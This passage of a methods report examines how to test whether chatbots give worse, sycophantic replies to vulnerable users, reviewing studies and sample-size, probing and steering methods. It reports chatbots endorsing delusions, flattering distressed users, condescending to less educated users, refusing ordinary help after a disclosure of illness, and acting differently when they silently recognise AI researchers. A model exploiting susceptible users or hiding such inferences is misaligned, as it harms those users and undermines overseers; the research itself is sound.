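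A stated diagnosis is easy to add but not very realistic, and it may trigger safeguards that subtler signs don't. *Reading Too Much Into It?* (2026) offers a useful model for milder signs, building short disclosures from items in standard depression and social anxiety questionnaires, such as sleeping badly, feeling drained or avoiding conversations with unfamiliar people. None of its published examples names an illness. A tester could start with one such symptom, add more, and finish with the diagnosis, to see at what point the replies change and in which direction.

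The signs should also include traits unrelated to vulnerability, such as liking red in the simulation by Williams and colleagues. Outsiders can only guess at these traits, but a company can search its feedback data for them.

### Scoring the replies blind

The grader should see the request and the reply but not the signs, which could influence the score. In Yildirim's study, for example, the automated judge never saw the bios.

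Removing the signs from the request doesn't always blind the graders, because a reply may mention those signs. If a reply begins "Since you haven't slept for four days", the tester can delete that clause before grading. Deleting too much would hide useful content, such as advice to see a doctor, so it helps to have a second grader score the complete replies. The tester can also ask graders to guess which version of the request each reply answered. If they do much better than chance, the scoring wasn't blind.

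A reply can be harmful because of what it leaves out. In *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?*, one of the versions with a disclosure came from a mother who needed practical guidance. In all three runs, the model gave her only emotional support and offered to provide the guidance if she asked again. It didn't do this when the same question contained no disclosure. A grader looking only for false or dangerous statements would have found nothing wrong.

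*The Granularity Gap* found with Gemini models that pass-or-fail grading can also miss sycophancy. A chatbot might decline to endorse Mark's resignation in both versions, yet call him a genius only when he seems ill. Graders should score how sycophantic each reply is as well as whether it passes.

### How many conversations a test needs

Suppose the tester wants to detect a rise in harmful replies from 10 to 15 percent. The usual standards are a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when there is no difference and an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference when it exists. The number of independent conversations needed in each group is approximately

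n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

With p₁ = 0.10 and p₂ = 0.15, this is 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or 682. A common, slightly more cautious version of the formula gives 686, so about 690 conversations per group is a sensible target. Detecting a rise from 10 to 20 percent takes only about 200 per group, but detecting a rise to 12 percent takes about 3,800. A test with 50 conversations per group could easily miss an effect that would harm many people in a product with millions of users.

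It matters that the replies are independent. Sending 20 requests 35 times each would also produce 700 replies per group, but they would mostly show how the chatbot handles those 20 requests. Suppose the effect of the signs averages 5 points but varies between requests with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 20 requests, the standard error of the average is about 2.8 points, so a typical result would not be statistically significant. With 700 different requests and one reply to each version, the standard error is about 1.8 points, so a typical result would be significant.

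Pairing can reduce the sample size needed if the same request usually gets the same verdict in both versions, because the tester then only has to explain the pairs that differ. Suppose that only the version with signs of susceptibility gets a harmful reply in 7.5 percent of pairs, and only the neutral version does in 2.5 percent. The difference is still 5 percentage points, but about 310 pairs are enough to detect it.

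A tester who tries many signs will get some false alarms by chance, so any sign that seems to matter needs another test on new requests.

### When the vulnerability is part of the request

Mark's case is easy to test because some healthy people also believe they have unified physics, so a tester can add or remove his insomnia without changing his claim. If he instead writes that his neighbours are putting thoughts into his head, the tester can't remove the sign of illness without changing the claim, because the claim he wants the chatbot to confirm is itself the sign that he is ill.

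The table uses invented rates at which a chatbot endorses each claim. One cell has to stay empty.

| Claim | No signs of illness | Signs of illness |
|---|---|---|
| "My equation unifies physics." | 10% | 15% |
| "My neighbours put thoughts into my head." | No such conversation | 40% |

The highest and lowest rates differ by 30 points. With the physics claim, the signs account for 5 points. The other 25 could arise because the chatbot handles strange claims badly whoever makes them, or because signs of illness have a much larger effect when the claim is a delusion. More conversations would not show which explanation is right, because none of them could fill the empty cell.

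A tester can partly avoid this problem by keeping the delusional claim in both versions and adding another sign, such as having stopped medication, to one of them. If the replies get worse with the added sign, they are cue-dependent. If they don't, the claim alone may already have given the chatbot the same information. The tester can also write the message as a worried sister reporting her brother's claim, but she wants help with him rather than confirmation, so the request changes too. A third option is to use a claim that is equally false but isn't a symptom, such as that the Earth is flat. This shows how readily the chatbot endorses false claims in general, though it may correct that claim well only because its training data contain so many rebuttals.

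A worse reply to a delusional claim therefore isn't evidence of targeting by itself, but it doesn't rule targeting out. For such claims, the investigator should report that the test could not separate the two explanations.

### Short biographies and stored profiles

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) is an early study of this kind, now mainly of historical interest. It placed short user biographies before multiple-choice questions. The biographies varied the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin, and a control condition had no biography. The study tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3-8B on 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 science questions.

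On the questions about misconceptions, all three models were less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than when they were given no biography. The drops were smaller on the science questions, and GPT-4's drop for less educated users was not statistically significant. Claude refused to answer less educated foreign users almost 11 percent of the time, compared with 3.61 percent in the control condition. The researchers found condescending or mocking language in 43.74 percent of its refusals to less educated users. It also refused to answer questions from less educated users from Iran or Russia on subjects such as nuclear power and anatomy, although it answered the same questions for other users.

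These replies were cue-dependent, since the questions stayed the same. But "targeted" in the title has a different meaning from the one used in this report. The questions contained no opinion for the model to agree with, so the study didn't measure sycophancy, and the researchers didn't test whether such users had rewarded bad answers. The biographies may also have conveyed more than schooling or language, as one refusal refers to the user's experiences "in your small village". Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their generated biographies were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the results.

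Stored memory is a more realistic way for a chatbot to learn about a user, and its effects differ between models. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that memory profiles were associated with more agreement in some models but not in Llama 4 Scout, and that context from the user did not make GPT 5.1 more sycophantic. The paper suggests that Llama may be bad at writing profiles from earlier conversations. If so, finding no effect would show only that the sign of susceptibility never reached the model in a usable form, so a tester should read the stored note before drawing a conclusion.

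*OP-Bench* (2026) tests assistants that have memory with questions written around each user's profile. The questions contain factual errors or exaggerated opinions that invite agreement. This is a good way to find sycophancy, but users with different profiles get different questions, so comparing their results would not isolate the effect of the memory. A matched version would send both users the same question and change only one line in the stored notes.

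### Does sadness make a warm chatbot less honest?

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) ran the best-known experiment on emotional signs, reported in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They trained a warmer version of each of five models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama, on real conversations with the chatbot's replies rewritten in a friendlier style. They asked the original and warmer versions the same factual and medical questions, sometimes adding a sentence in which the user expressed a feeling, a false belief or both. In one example, a user who feels down about everything asks whether the Earth is flat and adds that they think it is.

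Without any additions to the prompt, the warm models gave wrong answers 7.43 percentage points more often than the originals. This gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and shrank to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration or deference. Anger and happiness didn't change it significantly. A deferential user sounds easy to sway, so these results suggest that different signs of susceptibility can have opposite effects on the gap.

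The gap between the warm and original models can grow when users are sad even if the warm models don't give sad users answers that are 4.5 points worse than other users get. Suppose the original models were more careful with sad users, so that their error rate fell from 20 to 16 percent, while the warm models' rate stayed at 27.5 percent. The gap would grow from 7.5 to 11.5 points, although the warm models treated sad users like everyone else. To judge the warm chatbot, an investigator needs its own error rates with and without the sad sentence.

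The evidence that emotion increases agreement with false beliefs is also weaker than the abstract suggests. The warm models' error rate was 12.1 points higher than the originals' when users expressed both an emotion and a false belief, which the article contrasts with 6.8 points when they expressed neither. But the gap was already about 11 points when users expressed a false belief without emotion, so emotion seems to have added only about one point.

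The experiment makes a strong case that training for warmth causes the loss of accuracy. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, the change in errors ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warmth training did not use any user's approval, so a warm model isn't targeting sad people even if it gives them worse answers.

### Did SIM-VAIL find risks specific to vulnerable users?

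*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest simulated audit of chatbots with vulnerable users, using a method called SIM-VAIL. Its conversations are closer to the ones that worry people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played users with one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) or insecure attachment. Each user also had one of six aims, such as seeking confirmation of a belief or permission for a risky action. Claude had three conversations for each of the 30 combinations with each of nine chatbots, making 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Another model rated how concerning the chatbot's behaviour was on a scale from 1 to 10.

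Concerning behaviour was most severe with psychosis and mania and least severe with OCD. It also increased from turn to turn, most steeply with the first two conditions. The researchers then ran 18 control conversations with each chatbot, using simulated users who were psychologically healthy but had the same six aims. The chatbots scored significantly lower for concerning behaviour in these conversations. The researchers concluded that the risks were "specific to simulated users with a mental-health vulnerability" and not a general property of the chatbots.

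The control conversations can't support that conclusion, because the healthy users talked about different things. The simulator had instructions to keep every healthy user's scenario "non-clinical and non-crisis". A psychotic user seeking confirmation described being monitored or targeted, while a healthy one described something like a mistake at work or an awkward social moment. A depressed user considering a risky action was thinking of giving up on work, relationships and self-care, while a healthy one might be tempted to overspend.

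A chatbot that agrees with everything would tell a healthy user that a colleague's short email was probably unfriendly, and a psychotic user that someone in the car outside is probably watching him. A sensible judge would give the first reply a low score and the second a very high one, although the chatbot applied the same rule to both.

The simulated users also wrote their own messages as they went along, with instructions to steer the chatbot toward a failure. If a manic user's first message drew a slightly encouraging reply, the next message could build on it. By the fifth turn, the vulnerable and healthy conversations differed in their claims, their requests, the chatbot's earlier replies and the signs of illness. Clinicians who checked the ratings did not know which vulnerability each user had, but they could read the user's message, so they weren't blind in the way a matched comparison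 requires.

Another experiment by Weilnhammer and colleagues is more informative about causes. They took the first seriously concerning reply in each of roughly 500 conversations and regenerated it after both the user's real message and a calmer version. The replies to the calmer version were clearly less concerning. Most of the history stayed the same, so the chatbot did not behave badly just because the user had seemed ill earlier. But in the calmer version, the user was also more open to doubt and help and put less pressure on the chatbot, so the request and the signs of susceptibility again changed together.

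Part of the audit could be turned into a matched comparison fairly easily. The healthy user who is thinking of quitting a job could send the same messages again with signs of mania added. Giving the psychotic user's messages to a healthy user would be much harder, because that is the case with the empty cell.

### Chatbots that vary by profile and chatbots that don't

SIM-VAIL can still help in choosing which chatbots to test with a matched comparison. The researchers describe Grok 3, Grok 4 and Llama 3.1 70B as broadly concerning across the profiles, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as uniformly safe. GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and both Gemini 2.5 models varied more with the user's vulnerability and aim. All nine models date from September 2025 or earlier, so current products may behave differently.

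How consistently a chatbot behaves across profiles is not a reliable sign of whether it is uniformly sycophantic or responding to signs of susceptibility. Behaving badly with nearly every profile looks more like uniform sycophancy, while behaving badly with only some might be a response to signs of susceptibility. But all 30 profiles were of vulnerable people, so a chatbot could treat every one of them equally badly and still treat healthy people better. Consistency also depends on what a chatbot is compared with. The two Grok models were close to the other chatbots with OCD users but far more concerning than most with manic ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02 on a scale that starts at 1, which leaves almost no room for differences between users to appear.

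A chatbot whose behaviour varies by user profile may handle some subjects better than others. If it has learned to withhold reassurance from people with OCD but not to question grand plans, manic users will get worse replies than users with OCD because of what they ask. Sending the requests it handled badly both with and without the signs of susceptibility would test whether this is the explanation.

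### When disclosure makes replies more careful

The closest published test of a single added sign found no significant increase in harm. Besides the harmless tasks, Yildirim gave the same eight models 176 harmful ones and scored how fully the models carried them out. Adding "I have a mental health condition" to the bio lowered the average score in seven models and raised GPT 5.2's by 0.9 percentage points. None of these changes was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

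The confidence intervals are fairly narrow, with upper ends ranging from just below zero to 3.2 points. For each model, the data are therefore hard to reconcile with a rise as large as the 5 points in the sample-size example. This is evidence against a large harmful effect of that sentence on those tasks. The result has limited bearing on sycophancy, because users in the tasks asked the model to do something malicious rather than seeking approval for a false belief or a bad decision. Yildirim also used only one wording in the main experiment.

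Extra caution can make models less helpful. All eight models completed the harmless tasks less well after the disclosure, by 3.1 points on average, although again no single result remained significant after the correction. Claude Opus 4.5 had the largest drop, 6.2 points. A person who mentions an illness and then can't get help with an ordinary task gets worse service, even if a developer added the safeguard to protect people like them. In a smaller test of three models, mentioning a physical disability or a chronic health condition did not consistently have the same effect, so some models may respond to mental illness in particular.

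Protective responses can also hide harmful ones. Suppose a stated diagnosis lowers the rate of harmful replies from 10 to 4 percent because it triggers a safeguard, while breathless messages sent in the middle of the night raise it from 10 to 16 percent. A tester who averages the two rates will get 10 percent and find no effect. But if only one in ten vulnerable users states a diagnosis and the rest send the late-night messages, vulnerable users as a group get harmful replies 14.8 percent of the time. The tester should report each sign separately and, when combining them, weight each one by how often it occurs among real vulnerable users.

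## Deciding whether a difference in replies is targeting

Suppose a careful matched comparison finds that a chatbot more often encourages Mark to quit his job when he mentions going four days without sleep. Its replies are cue-dependent, and uniform sycophancy can't explain the difference. But targeting is only one possible cause, so to establish it, an investigator also needs evidence that the chatbot learned to reply this way because people like Mark rewarded such replies.

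### Five possible causes

The remark about insomnia could make the replies worse in at least five ways, and each predicts something else that a tester can check:

- The chatbot may mirror emotion. If Mark sounds excited, it sounds excited too, and an excited reply is more likely to endorse his plan. A healthy person who sounds equally excited should get the same reply, and a calm mention of insomnia should change little.
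- It may guess what he wants. Exhausted people often want comfort more than criticism, so the remark may lead the chatbot to comfort him. Adding "I want your honest assessment" to both versions should remove the difference.
- It may slip into role-play. The sleepless genius is a familiar figure in fiction, and the chatbot may simply continue the story. The difference should shrink if both versions make clear that the events are real.
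- It may drift from its usual character, as some models do in emotional conversations. It should then behave oddly in other ways too, such as claiming to be conscious.
- It may have learned from feedback that people who mention insomnia approve of encouragement. Harmful replies should then follow the likelihood of approval and become more common during feedback training.

These causes can overlap, because feedback training could also teach a chatbot to mirror emotions or to assume that distressed people want comfort. The habit is targeting if the chatbot learned it because distressed users rewarded harmful comfort, but not if it came from novels and advice columns, even if the replies are identical.

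Some checks are also more informative when they give one result than the other. For example, if asking for an honest assessment removes the difference, targeting is still possible, because people who ask for honesty are probably less likely to reward flattery. If the difference remains, the chatbot's guess about what Mark wants is a poor explanation for it.

### How emotion changes replies

Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, ran a matched comparison on seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used 200 Reddit posts in which people described a conflict and asked whether they were in the wrong. Each model first judged the posts as a stranger's account, then replied to the same posts as if the user had written them. In some runs, a note placed before the conversation said that the user had recently been feeling a particular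 emotion.

When a model had judged the author to be in the wrong, it left that judgment out of 27.7 to 46.3 percent of its replies to the author, depending on the model. A note about loneliness raised this rate by 12.9 percentage points on average, and a note about distress raised it by 10.3. But a note about joy, which isn't a sign of susceptibility, also raised it by 7.8 points, more than half the increase for loneliness. No control note gave an unemotional detail about the user, so part of the effect might come from any personal information.

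The change in the replies doesn't fit targeting well either. On 400 posts that expressed unpopular opinions, notes about negative emotions mostly led the models to avoid taking a position, and full agreement generally became less common. When GPT-4o had disagreed with an opinion in its independent judgment, a note about distress made it avoid taking a position 57.9 percentage points more often, although this figure comes from only about 38 posts. Evasion can harm someone who needs a warning, and some users may reward it, but a chatbot that had learned that distressed people reward praise should praise them more.

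Distress also seems to matter less than an explicit request for reassurance. In a small check of alternative wordings, *SyPS* measured how often models agreed with statements that contained an unsupported assumption. A request for reassurance raised agreement by 22.4 points, while an expression of distress lowered it by 0.8. When Reddit users had judged a poster to be in the wrong, a request for reassurance made models side with the poster 15.3 points more often, and an expression of distress 5.2 points. By the definitions used here, agreeing more because the user asks for reassurance is uniform sycophancy.

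*SyPS* required models to choose between two verdicts in these tests, whereas Li, Menon and colleagues let them answer freely. This may be why distress had a larger effect in the free replies, where a model could leave out a judgment it would have given if asked. A tester can check this by following each free reply with a direct question, such as "Was I in the wrong?"

### Drift from the assistant character

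Developers train chatbots to play a helpful assistant, but the underlying models can play many other characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how far three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) moved away from the assistant character during conversations.

The researchers had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They took the average activations when the model behaved normally and subtracted the average when it was fully playing a role. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along this axis indicates how close the model is to its usual character.

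Other AI models then simulated the users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed close to the assistant character when users wanted help with code or writing, but drifted away from it when users worked through emotional problems or discussed the nature of AI. In one conversation about AI consciousness, Qwen replied to a user with a worried family that the user was "touching the edges of something real".

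Drift is a serious alternative explanation to targeting because it doesn't require anyone's approval. When the researchers pushed two models without assistant training along the axis, the models were more likely to describe themselves as helpful figures such as therapists, so the axis already had a related meaning before any feedback training. Calm conversations about AI can also cause drift, so an investigator can check whether the chatbot starts endorsing false claims in those conversations too. If it does, drift becomes a more plausible explanation for what it writes to vulnerable users.

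The study doesn't isolate the effect of vulnerability, because the emotional conversations also differed from the coding ones in topic and in what users requested. The researchers could predict 53 to 77 percent of the variation in a model's position from the user's latest message, and they conclude that this message matters more than the model's previous position. But messages within a conversation tend to resemble one another, so the latest one also carries information about earlier ones.

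The link between drift and harm is also uncertain for vulnerable users. Models that had drifted further from the assistant character were more likely to answer a harmful question on the next turn (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52), but the researchers had caused that drift by assigning roles. The evidence for vulnerable users is a few case studies in which a person or an AI model imitated the user.

To limit drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum position on the axis:

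h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0).

Here h is the model's activations at one layer, v is the axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the minimum. The formula raises the position h·v to τ if it is lower and otherwise changes nothing. Applying the formula at several layers reduced harmful replies by nearly 60 percent in tests that used an assigned character to get around the model's safety training. Scores on four ability tests did not fall. When the researchers replayed the case studies with the same user messages, the replies became more careful.

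An investigator could use this method on both versions of Mark's conversation. If it removed the difference between them, the harm would depend on drift. But feedback training might have taught the chatbot to leave its usual character with users who reward it, and the method would suppress that learned behavior too.

### Who would reward the reply?

The most informative behavioural test varies distress and likely approval separately, since some distressed people would hate to have a bad plan praised and some calm people would love it. If the chatbot is targeting users, harmful replies should go to people who are likely to approve of them, rather than following distress or tone as they would under the other causes.

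Suppose a company finds in its feedback data that, whether or not they are distressed, users who mention chess usually give harmful praise a thumbs up and users who mention gardening usually give it a thumbs down. The tester sends the same request with each combination of hobby and signs of distress. The invented figures show how often the chatbot would praise a bad plan.

| Signs in the conversation | If replies follow distress | If replies follow approval |
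|---|---|---|
| Distress and chess | 20% | 20% |
| Distress and gardening | 20% | 10% |
| No distress, chess | 10% | 20% |
| No distress, gardening | 10% | 10% |

A tester who compared only distressed chess players with calm gardeners would find a 10-point difference whether the chatbot was responding to the distress or to the hobby. Including distressed gardeners and calm chess players lets the tester tell which it was. The signs must not include a stated preference, such as "I hate flattery", because that would change what the user is asking for.

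The chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues, which learned to harm users who liked red, would show the pattern in the last column.

A chatbot whose replies vary with distress may still be targeting susceptible users, because it can only respond to approval it can predict. Suppose 60 percent of distressed users reward praise, and nothing in their messages distinguishes them from the other 40 percent. In the earlier payoff example, validation was the better choice when more than about 45 percent of users with a given sign were gameable. Training would therefore favour praising all distressed users, including those who dislike it. An investigator would need evidence about how the model learned this behaviour to recognise it as targeting.

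### What a model has inferred about the user

Researchers with access to a model's activations can look for its inferences about the user, often with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a trait from the activations. In an early example, *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes on Llama 2 Chat 13B. In artificial conversations, the probes identified the user's age group, gender, education and socioeconomic status with 94 to 98 percent accuracy.

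Newer methods can detect a model's less obvious inferences about its user. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, trained a decoder to extract these beliefs from the model's activations, and found that this worked better than asking the model directly. They warn, for example, that a model could infer that a user is paranoid and then reinforce unfounded fears. Such a reply would be cue-dependent, but it could have causes other than approval from paranoid users.

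Finding a representation of vulnerability in a model is weak evidence of targeting, because a model also needs one to protect people. A chatbot can't respond carefully to Mark's illness unless it detects the signs. A uniformly sycophantic chatbot may also detect them without changing its replies. An investigator has to find out whether the representation changes the replies, and whether it makes them better or worse.

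Probes can also fail on real conversations. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared probes on three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Probes trained on messages with explicit statements or stereotypes about the user scored 0.98 to 0.99 out of 1 on similar messages, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 on the same kind of conversation. A probe trained on sentences like "I'm easily talked into things" may therefore detect little more than such sentences.

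### Changing what the model has inferred

Researchers can test whether a chatbot's inference about a user affects its replies by changing that inference inside the model while keeping the conversation the same. When Chen and colleagues set the user's inferred socioeconomic status to low, a chatbot that had suggested direct flights to Hawaii claimed there were none.

Holmov and colleagues developed a method for both reading and changing such inferences. It works in four steps:

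1. The model reads a conversation and answers multiple-choice questions about the user, such as whether they seem sad, or whether they want the truth or confirmation.
2. A small trainable component compresses the model's activations from that conversation into 128 numbers.
3. A second component adds these numbers to the activations of a copy of the model that has seen the questions but not the conversation.
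4. Training adjusts both components until the copy gives nearly the same answers as the original.

The 128 numbers then encode much of what the model has inferred about the user, whether or not it is true. Changing them can also change the model's behaviour. When the researchers made Llama-3.1-8B treat users as well-meaning instead of malicious, its refusal rate on the same set of harmful requests fell from 98 to 62 percent. Random changes of the same size had a much weaker effect.

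The experiment measured refusals, not sycophancy, but an investigator could use the same approach with Mark. The investigator would keep the insomnia remark in the conversation and change the inferred distress in one run and the inferred wish for confirmation in another. The investigator could also remove either inference by setting it to its average value across users. If removing the inferred wish for confirmation ended the harmful praise, and removing the inferred distress didn't, the chatbot would seem to be responding to its guess about what Mark wants.

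It is hard to change only one of a model's inferences about a user. In Llama, attempts to change a chosen inferred trait succeeded 78 percent of the time, but they also changed the model's answers about other traits 37 percent of the time on average. Making a user seem more trusting moved the activations in almost the same direction as making them seem well-meaning. A chatbot might therefore appear to take advantage of trusting people when it is just less suspicious of them.

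Internal evidence may still distinguish causes that produce similar text. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), Jain, Yost and Abdullah studied three proposed kinds of sycophancy in 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier given only the replies identified the kind correctly 57.8 percent of the time, while the model's activations from the fourteenth layer onward separated all three perfectly. This doesn't give us a way to detect targeting, because nobody has shown that any of the three kinds comes from susceptible users' approval. Even a clean intervention shows only which inference affects the reply, not how the model came to use it that way.

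### Comparing versions before and after feedback training

To find out how the model learned the behaviour, an investigator needs checkpoints, the copies of the model that developers usually save at different stages of training. The investigator can send the same matched conversations to the checkpoints from just before and just after feedback training. If signs of susceptibility raise the rate of harmful replies by 2 percentage points in the earlier checkpoint and 9 points in the later one, something during feedback training added 7 points.

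A general rise in sycophancy can widen an existing gap, as in the earlier before-and-after comparisons, so the investigator should choose in advance whether to compare differences or ratios. The training stage may also have included changes unrelated to users' ratings, as the GPT-4o update of April 2025 did.

If the feedback data show that users with the signs rated harmful replies higher than other users did, the company can isolate the effect of those ratings by repeating the training from the same checkpoint and replacing them with the same number of ratings from other users. A difference in replies that appears only with the original ratings would be strong evidence of targeting. Repeating a full training run is expensive, but the company could start with a smaller model.

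If the gap existed before feedback training, that training didn't create the gap but may have widened it. The investigator should also check whether an earlier stage used ratings from ordinary users, because the model a company calls its starting point may already have been trained on them.

### What written reasoning adds

Some models write out their reasoning before they reply. A passage such as "this user will like me more if I agree" gives an investigator a lead, but as the trained example showed, such passages are rare and may not reveal the real cause.

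The absence of such passages isn't reassuring either. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found that models including Claude Sonnet 5 can behave differently when they infer that the user is a particular AI researcher or belongs to certain AI organisations, for example by being less suspicious of potentially harmful requests. According to Holmov and colleagues, the models rarely mentioned that they had recognised the user. A chatbot could also respond to signs of illness without mentioning them.

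If a well-known researcher signs the test messages or leaves a work email address in the chatbot's context, the chatbot may reply differently than it would to Mark.

### What each hypothesis predicts

The table compares four hypotheses about how a chatbot treats susceptible users. "Protective" means signs of susceptibility make its replies more careful. "Cue-dependent without exploitation" means these signs make its replies worse for some reason other than those users' approval.

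| Observation | Uniform | Protective | Cue-dependent without exploitation | Targeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tester adds signs of susceptibility to the same request | No change | More careful replies | Worse replies | Worse replies |
| Distressed users would reject validation | No change | More careful replies | Worse replies | Little change, if the chatbot can recognise these users |
| Calm users would reward validation | No change | Little change | Little change | Worse replies, if the chatbot can recognise these users |
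| The replies change in a particular way | No consistent change | More warnings and offers of help | Evasion, excitement or odd claims, depending on the cause | More of whatever these users reward |
| The company trains on user feedback | No gap appears | Any gap favours susceptible users | A gap may exist already or grow for other reasons | A gap appears or grows because of these users' ratings |
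| Researchers remove the relevant inference | No change | Less careful replies | Better replies | Better replies |
| A probe detects vulnerability | Possible | Expected | Likely | Likely, unless the trigger is an unrelated trait |

Adding signs and removing inferences give the same results in the last two columns. These tests can show that replies are cue-dependent, but the investigator needs evidence about approval to decide between the two explanations. A chatbot can also fit more than one column, because it may respond differently to different signs.

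### How much one test should change the odds

Suppose an investigator starts with odds of 1 to 9 for targeting against uniform sycophancy. If these are the only two possibilities, the probability of targeting is 10 percent. These odds are an illustration, not an estimate for any real chatbot.

The investigator then runs a matched comparison that has an 80 percent chance of finding a difference if the chatbot targets susceptible users, and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. The rule for updating is

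new odds = old odds × (chance of this result under targeting / chance of this result under uniform sycophancy).

| Result | Calculation | New odds | Chance of targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No difference | 1/9 × 0.20/0.95 | 0.023 | About 2% |
| Worse replies to susceptible users | 1/9 × 0.80/0.05 | 1.78 | About 64% |

The 2 percent figure assumes that the investigator tested the signs the chatbot responds to. If there were an even chance that the chatbot responds only to signs the investigator didn't try, a test of a targeting chatbot would find no difference 57.5 percent of the time instead of 20 percent. The chance of targeting after finding no difference would then be about 6 percent.

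The 64 percent figure depends heavily on the starting odds. A positive result would raise the chance of targeting to only about 14 percent if the starting odds were 1 to 99, but to about 94 percent if they were even.

The 64 percent figure also leaves out the other causes of cue-dependent replies. Suppose the investigator starts with odds of 1 to 9 to 2 for targeting, uniform sycophancy and the other causes, and that the other causes would produce a positive result 80 percent of the time, as targeting would. After a positive result, the chance of targeting is about 28 percent, compared with 16 percent for uniform sycophancy and 56 percent for the other causes. The test has made uniform sycophancy much less likely, but the other causes remain twice as likely as targeting.

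Repeating the same test with more conversations wouldn't change that ratio, but testing whether calm users who reward validation also get worse replies could change it. If this second test had an 80 percent chance of a positive result under targeting and a 5 percent chance under either alternative, a positive result would raise the probability of targeting from 28 percent to about 86 percent.
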